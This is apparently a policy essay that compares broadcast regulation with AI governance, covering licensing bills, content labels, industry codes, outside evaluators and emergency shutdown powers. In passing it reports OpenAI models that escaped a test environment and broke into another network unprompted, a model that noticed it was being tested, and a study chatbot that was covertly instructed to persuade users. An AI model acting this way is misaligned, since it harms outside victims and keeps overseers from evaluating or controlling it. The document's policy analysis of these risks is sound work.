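The main obstacle was finding chances to mention basic income. The researchers chose the topic because it comes up easily in talk about work and money. They also paid participants to have ten conversations a week and, after the first five weeks, added economic news and suggested questions to the app. Even so, 40 percent of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw an argument about basic income. The arguments had little effect on those who saw them, probably because a passing remark is much less persuasive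 than a whole conversation. Participants also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it.

This is the best evidence that paid trials overstate how much chatbots change opinion in everyday use, but it does not show that the effect is negligible. Although the estimate is one point, the data are consistent with anything from a small backlash to a gain of 3.7 points, a range that includes the 2.9 points that five weeks of Nazi-controlled radio added to the party's vote. The researchers also restrained the chatbot to avoid suspicion and relied on instructions rather than special training in persuasion. However, they tested an issue on which few people have firm views, and they expect smaller effects in a heated election.

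A company that pushes too hard risks losing users to a rival, but this restrains it only if a rival exists. German listeners in 1933 had one national network, so Goebbels did not need to hide what he was doing or worry that the audience would switch. The trials provide little evidence about a government that controls the only permitted chatbot, or about a service people depend on too heavily to leave.

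Warning people to expect persuasion may be a quick defence. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) randomly showed some participants a general warning before they talked to a model that was trying to change their views, and found that it helped protect them. A company could add such a warning in days. Telling people only that AI wrote a message may not be enough, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that such labels do not make messages less persuasive. The EU's new duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot may therefore do little against persuasion by itself.

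### Whether the failures came from lack of time

The worst failures in broadcasting had little to do with a lack of time. Germany had rules, committees and a ban on partisan programmes by the end of 1926, more than six years before Hitler took office. Its system failed because earlier governments had removed everyone outside the ministries who could object. Rwanda could draw on seventy years of other countries' experience, and its government had made the radio station RTLM promise not to incite hatred about six months before the genocide. More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to take RTLM away from the president's circle.

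American delays also came more from politics than from a shortage of time. The Attorney General pointed out the weakness in the 1912 radio law within months, but Congress did not fix it for 14 years. After the Surgeon General's report on smoking, Congress barred federal agencies from requiring health warnings in cigarette advertisements until 1969. A few more years' notice would probably not have changed either decision.

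Delay did matter when it let some people establish themselves before the rules came. Many of the colleges that ran radio stations in the early 1920s had stopped broadcasting by the time anyone thought of reserving channels for them. During the four-year freeze on new television stations, owners who already had permission to broadcast built audiences that later rivals could not match. Bernardi and colleagues worry that some harms from AI could likewise become permanent if nobody checks them early, as when a shock to the job market turns into lasting social instability.

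Acting quickly has its own risks. Papen rewrote Germany's radio rules without a vote in parliament, and Hitler inherited them within months. The White House's control over the release of advanced AI models also needed no vote, and a later president would inherit it.

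## Which broadcast-era mechanisms carry over to AI

Governments are now trying several broadcast-era tools on AI companies, including control over the release of new models. These tools suited broadcasting because there were few transmitters, the state had a scarce resource to trade for good behaviour, and anyone could hear what a station put out. AI shares these features only in part.

### What made broadcasting governable

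In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission could list every American broadcaster by name, and an unlicensed station revealed its location whenever it transmitted. Even fewer companies build the most capable AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five at the frontier. Training their models takes huge numbers of expensive chips, in data centres that are hard to hide.

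Many more developers work below the frontier, and some publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. People with enough hardware can then run or alter the model without permission. The developer can't recall the copies, so a regulator can't have the model withdrawn.

Spectrum has no close equivalent in AI. A station licence protected its holder from interference by other stations on the same channel, and only the state could provide that protection. Chatbots don't interfere with each other in this way, so AI companies don't need it. Governments can still offer them contracts, land for data centres or protection from lawsuits, and attach duties in return. But an AI company can refuse these offers and stay in business, whereas a radio station could not operate without a frequency.

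The third difference is that chatbot conversations are private. Civil rights groups could show that WLBT's logs were false because they had watched its programmes. Nobody outside the company can check millions of separate chats this way. But AI is easier to check in advance, because an evaluator can put thousands of questions to a model before its release, while regulators could not hear broadcasts before they aired.

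The table pairs each broadcast-era mechanism with its nearest AI counterpart from 2025 and 2026.

| Mechanism | In broadcasting | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | American station licences from 1927 | Bills in Congress on approving or blocking models |
| Public provider | The BBC | Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss model |
| Sponsor identification | American rules on paid programmes | EU labels for AI content |
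| Balance rules | The Fairness Doctrine | US order on neutrality in federal AI purchases |
| Industry codes | The American broadcasters' code of 1939 | Company safety frameworks |
| Inspection | Viewers' monitoring of WLBT | Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Treaties | The 1936 convention | Talks between the United States and China |
| Emergency shutdown | Jamming, proposed for RTLM | The US order against two Anthropic models |

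### Licences and the three bills in Congress

A licence restrains its holder if the state can refuse it, catch people who operate without it, and revoke it. The state can do all three when a company runs a model on its own computers and sells access over the internet. With an open-weight model, the state can exercise this control only before the weights are published.

US law does not require a licence for AI. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), directs agencies to protect government systems from AI-enabled risks and work with companies on security. The preamble of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* rejects "overly burdensome regulation". Companies may submit models for review before release. Built In's *Trump’s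 AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing", but in practice the administration has been requiring approval.

Three bills would put government oversight of advanced models on a statutory footing, in quite different ways.

| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Rep. Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
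| Stage in early December 2026 | Introduced on 3 December | Revised since July | Discussion draft |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule on release | Needs approval | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block dangerous models | Must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |

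Of the three bills, the MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, most resembles a broadcast licence. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. No broadcasting law went that far, since the FCC limited a station's power and hours but never how quickly RCA could improve its equipment.

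The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, which is longer than the jump in Remote Labor Index scores took.

The FRONTIER Act relies more on disclosure. As introduced in July, it required developers to publish a report on each new frontier model's abilities and risks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on that version, notes that it also created a public register of large developers and required them to disclose their owners. Congress had similar worries in 1927, when it limited foreign ownership of stations. The bill gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, and three of its four definitions of such an incident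 required no actual harm. The commentary criticizes the bill for letting officials see a lot but act only on large events.

How much a testing requirement restrains a company depends on whom delay hurts. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework under which CAISI would have to test every frontier model before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement would therefore restrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. In broadcast licensing, delay hurt the applicant instead. That gave the FCC great power but also protected companies that already had stations, most obviously during the television freeze.

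In Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* (2023), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, compares a federal AI licence to a moat around a castle, because rivals must get past officials before they can compete, and big companies have the most influence with officials. He wasn't surprised that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Brad Smith had asked for licensing. American radio history supports him, since the established stations kept their channels after 1927 while educational stations disappeared. A size threshold would reduce the problem. The July version of the FRONTIER Act applied its verification duty only to "very large" developers, so a start-up could train a modest model without meeting it.

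Licensing could work for the handful of companies at the frontier, as long as the regulator has enough staff to test their models. It offers little protection against models that people have already downloaded.

### Wheeler's case for regulating effects

Wheeler would mostly regulate what AI does rather than the technology itself. His earlier Brookings essay, *History's message about regulating AI*, compares regulating the technology to regulating the wind and recommends storm-proofing houses instead. His precedents are the railways, where American lawmakers controlled rates and worker safety rather than tracks and switches, and the telegraph, where they required fair access to the wires. A single rule covering AI in both video games and power stations would be too strict for one or too lax for the other.

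By 2023 he was sorting AI's harms by how new they are. AI can make old crimes easier to commit, and existing law already covers those. For example, the Federal Trade Commission has warned that a swindler can clone a relative's voice from three seconds of audio, but the call is still fraud. AI also worsens problems that lawmakers had left alone on the internet, such as the collection of personal data. For dangers in the models themselves, he proposes a *duty of care*, an obligation on providers to identify and reduce possible harms. Senate negotiators have taken up the same idea. Their September draft combined a duty of care with a power to block models, and would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

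The history is more mixed than Wheeler suggests, because lawmakers have regulated technology directly when the machine caused the harm or when compensation afterwards was a poor substitute for prevention. In 1893 Congress required railways to fit power brakes and automatic couplers. The Radio Act controlled each station's frequency and power because the transmitters caused the interference.

Rules about effects work when somebody can detect the harm, find the person responsible and make them pay. An employer that screens applicants with a biased system is easy to find. Someone who attacks a hospital with a downloaded model may be hard to find, and no fine would repair the damage from an engineered pathogen. Wheeler's earlier essay also assumed that human-like AI was not coming quickly. In July 2026, during an internal test at OpenAI, models escaped their test environment and broke into another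 organisation's network without being told to. The duty of care suits that case better than the storm-proofing, because OpenAI was in a far better position than its victim to prevent the break-in.

### Public AI

A public broadcaster needs funding that ministers can't easily cut and programmes that people want. The BBC also had the advantage of a monopoly, which no public AI provider has and none should be given after Germany's experience.

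The clearest example so far is Apertus, which two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. They published the parameters, training data and code, so outsiders can check how they made it. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, which makes it much smaller than the leading commercial models. The developers trained it on text in more than a thousand languages, including Romansh and Swiss German, which commercial developers have little reason to serve.

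California's 2025 law on frontier AI set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, but left the funding to a later budget. This resembles the FCC's decision in 1952 to reserve television channels for education, which mattered only once Congress paid for programmes 15 years later.

Public AI could fill gaps in the market, as *Sesame Street* did for children's television, and give officials and researchers experience building models. But it does not restrain a private company with a more dangerous model, and a public developer that publishes its model's parameters gives up control of them, like any other developer.

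### Labels for AI content

Since 1927, American radio stations have had to announce who paid for a programme. The rule works because the station knows who paid, and because the name helps listeners decide how far to trust what they hear.

Besides its rules on chatbots and deepfakes, the EU's AI Act requires companies that make generative systems to mark their output in a form that software can detect. Publishers of AI-written text on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Wheeler also favours labels, especially for audio and video.

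These labels show voters that AI made a video, but not which party ordered it. A separate EU regulation, in force for most purposes since October 2025, comes closer to the radio rule because it requires political advertisements to name whoever paid for them.

Neither rule would have caught the hidden arguments that Velez and colleagues gave their chatbot, whose users knew they were talking to AI. The equivalent of naming a sponsor would be to disclose who had told the chatbot to promote a view or a product. Companies could do this for their own services, because they write the instructions or know which customer did.

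Enforcement of rules for labeling AI content will be uneven, because people can strip labels from a file and someone running an open-weight model at home can leave them off. Labels cost little, so they are worth having for companies that obey the law, but propagandists can ignore them.

### Balance rules and the First Amendment

The Fairness Doctrine depended on output that everyone could hear and on the Supreme Court's argument from scarcity. AI offers neither.

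The Supreme Court refused to extend the broadcast exception to the internet in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), partly because the internet has no comparable scarcity. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, a majority wrote that the government may not correct what it considers bias in the mix of speech that a private platform presents. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to decide at that early stage that they do. Even if chatbots turn out to have less protection than newspapers, a general rule on their politics would be hard to defend in court. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a narrower California law, against deceptive election deepfakes, on First Amendment grounds.

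The German court's argument based on the high cost of television would apply better to AI, because training a frontier model is also very expensive. But users can switch between several rival chatbots in a minute, while West Germans in 1961 had no such choice of channels.

President Trump avoided the constitutional problem by setting conditions on what the government buys. His order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because the model falls short, the supplier may have to pay to remove it. Suppliers can show compliance by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the developer's standing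 instructions to the model.

The disclosure option is sensible, and governments may choose what they buy. But the order defines neutrality partly by listing ideas the administration dislikes, including critical race theory and "unconscious bias", and it lists no equivalent ideas from the right. Companies also sell versions of the same models to the public, so a rule for federal purchases could affect the answers everyone gets. The Supreme Court has set some limits on using government money to influence speech. In 2013 it ruled that the government could not require health charities to adopt its position on prostitution in order to receive funding.

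Balance rules are the broadcast mechanism least suited to AI, at least in the United States. Evaluators can test, for example, whether a model refuses to write a speech for one party that it would write for the other, but they have no agreed way to decide what a balanced answer on abortion looks like. The FCC didn't either, so it asked only whether a station had aired the other side somewhere in its programming. That test doesn't carry over to a private conversation, which has no other programming where the other side could appear.

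### Industry codes

Members tend to follow a voluntary code when they can punish breaches and expect something worse if the code fails. The code American broadcasters used to take Father Coughlin off the air met both conditions.

AI companies began by writing separate codes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a safety framework in 2023 or 2024, setting out tests for dangerous abilities and the safeguards that should follow. No company can enforce another's framework. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, an example of how competition can weaken a voluntary rule.

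In September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The six are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Their outside auditors are due by 31 December, and they have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Pressure from the White House gives the companies a reason to comply, as pressure from the FCC did in 1939. But no statute compels them to, so that pressure will last only while the White House remains interested.

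States have gone further by making company promises legally binding. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares laws in California, New York and Illinois on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports. Under California's law, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes and can face fines if it doesn't. A drawback is that a company can avoid violations by promising less in its framework.

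Wheeler's version would close that gap by no longer leaving the first draft to the companies. An agency would name a problem, publish its own analysis and set a deadline. Experts from industry, government and civil society would then propose a code, which the agency could edit line by line and enforce. The United States already does something similar in finance, where an industry body polices brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Wheeler's version is the most promising use of industry codes for AI, because engineers can update a code faster than Congress can amend a law. Congress would still need to pass a statute to create the agency.

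### Outside evaluators

Inspection requires that inspectors can examine the product itself rather than the company's account of it, that they can publish what they find, and that someone is obliged to act on the findings. The coalition against WLBT could monitor the station's broadcasts and publish its findings without the station's permission, but it needed a court to compel action.

AI evaluators depend on invitations from the companies they evaluate. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had received access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce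 and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

This is better access than any broadcasting regulator had, but it depends on the companies' consent, which bank examiners don't need. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) supports independent monitors inside AI companies and argues that a law should require them everywhere. His bill and the SAFE AI Act would do this in different ways. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks a government team could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing, because there are only about five frontier companies. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* favours licensed private verifiers because adequate safety tests don't exist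 yet. That is a reason to pay several groups to invent tests, but it also means that today's inspectors can't certify that a model is safe.

Private inspectors also need protection from pressure by the companies that hire them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, to report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the companies.

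A radio station sent the same signal to inspectors and listeners, but an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested. Evaluators who work inside a company can partly get round this problem by studying records of ordinary use, which outsiders can't see. Inspection therefore carries over well, and the other mechanisms depend on it, because a regulator can't refuse a licence or enforce a safety code without knowing what the model does.

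### Treaties and the talks with China

The 1936 convention failed because the governments that most needed restraining did not join and the remedy was too slow. Agreements about frequencies, such as the US–Mexican one that helped to stop John Brinkley, did better because both countries gained from less interference.

American and Chinese officials have so far agreed on little in writing. In September 2026, Axios reported that the two governments would hold regular talks and set up a channel for AI incidents (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). After their leaders met in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, November 2026), but no written statement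 released after the talks included that promise.

The incident channel is the more useful part because it resembles a frequency agreement. If an AI agent escapes and starts breaking into foreign networks, both governments want to know quickly that it isn't an attack. Each can also see whether the other answers. A promise about military decisions is much harder to check, since neither side will show the other its command systems. A treaty on what chatbots say would probably fail as the 1936 convention did, because the two governments treat political speech so differently.

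### Emergency shutdown

An emergency shutdown needs someone with the authority to order it and the technical means to carry it out. American officials had neither ready when they discussed jamming RTLM. An episode in June 2026 showed that shutting down an AI is technically easy when it runs on a company's own computers.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to immediately cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the rest of the restrictions on 30 June (dates from Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

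The department had used an export law because it had no power designed for this. In July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other senior officials, could order developers to use it. Responses would escalate in steps with an incident's severity, and companies would have to keep records to help investigators learn from what happened.

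Those steps improve on June's order, which cut off every user in order to exclude some. They will matter more as hospitals and companies come to depend on AI, because switching it off will itself cause harm. The bill can't help with models that people have already downloaded. It would also need fast detection, since the OpenAI models that broke into another network in July did so during a test, before any official could have given an order. Still, a planned shutdown power is easier to use on a hosted model than jamming was on a radio station, and Congress could write one now.

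### Who holds the power next

Nearly every tool in the broadcast record later came under the control of people its designers had not planned for. Examples include Bredow's centralised radio network and the public interest test that Brendan Carr now applies.

The June order against Anthropic raises the same worry about AI, because nobody outside the government can be sure why the department issued it. Lieu's office attributes it to the models' advanced hacking abilities. The senators say officials cited an undisclosed security concern and later described it as a narrow "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, notes that the restrictions came after the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, and that Anthropic still hadn't learned the reason for them when they ended. The Pentagon applied that label after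 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The order may have been a justified response to a security flaw, but a government that wanted to punish a company for such a refusal could have issued the same order.

One protection is a narrow test, such as the one Anthropic proposed in a confidential draft bill that Politico obtained. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the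 result, and the law would override some state rules.

A company that drafts its own regulation deserves suspicion, as the broadcasters did when they asked in 1925 for a licensing test that favoured existing stations. A high threshold limits government interference with Anthropic, but it would also stop an official who disliked a model's politics from acting against it. The "public interest" standard did not give Shuler or ABC that protection. Requiring the danger to be "imminent" is a weakness, because someone might misuse an open-weight model a year after its release, when nobody can withdraw it, and a court might not call that danger imminent before the release. Judges in the Rwandan media trial had a similar difficulty with broadcasts that stirred up hatred months before the genocide began. A better test for open-weight models would be based on how severe and how reversible the harm is,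 without requiring it to be imminent.

Another protection is to divide the power. According to the Washington Examiner article, the original FRONTIER bill would have required a state or federal attorney general to ask a court to block a model. A judge would have ruled before any order was issued, whereas ABC got a ruling only afterwards. The SAFE AI Act would give the decision to the Commerce Secretary. Its sponsors promise due process, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and would let states adopt stronger protections, so states could still act if the federal regulator stopped enforcing the law. All three bills place the new regulator in the Commerce Department. Congress rejected that arrangement for radio in 1927, when it created a commission rather than leave licensing with Hoover. A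 commission doesn't remove the risk, as Carr's FCC shows, but its members can at least dissent in public.

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act early in 2027, most of its measures would start in the second half of 2028, a few months before a new president takes office. Members of Congress would therefore be voting to give the Act's main powers to the next president without knowing who that will be.

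Refusing to create any such power can also do harm, as Rwanda's unenforced agreement with RTLM showed. The risk of abuse is easier to accept where officials must prove something that others can check, such as that a model helps a novice make a pathogen. A company can challenge that finding with its own tests, but it has no comparable way to prove that its model is ideologically neutral.
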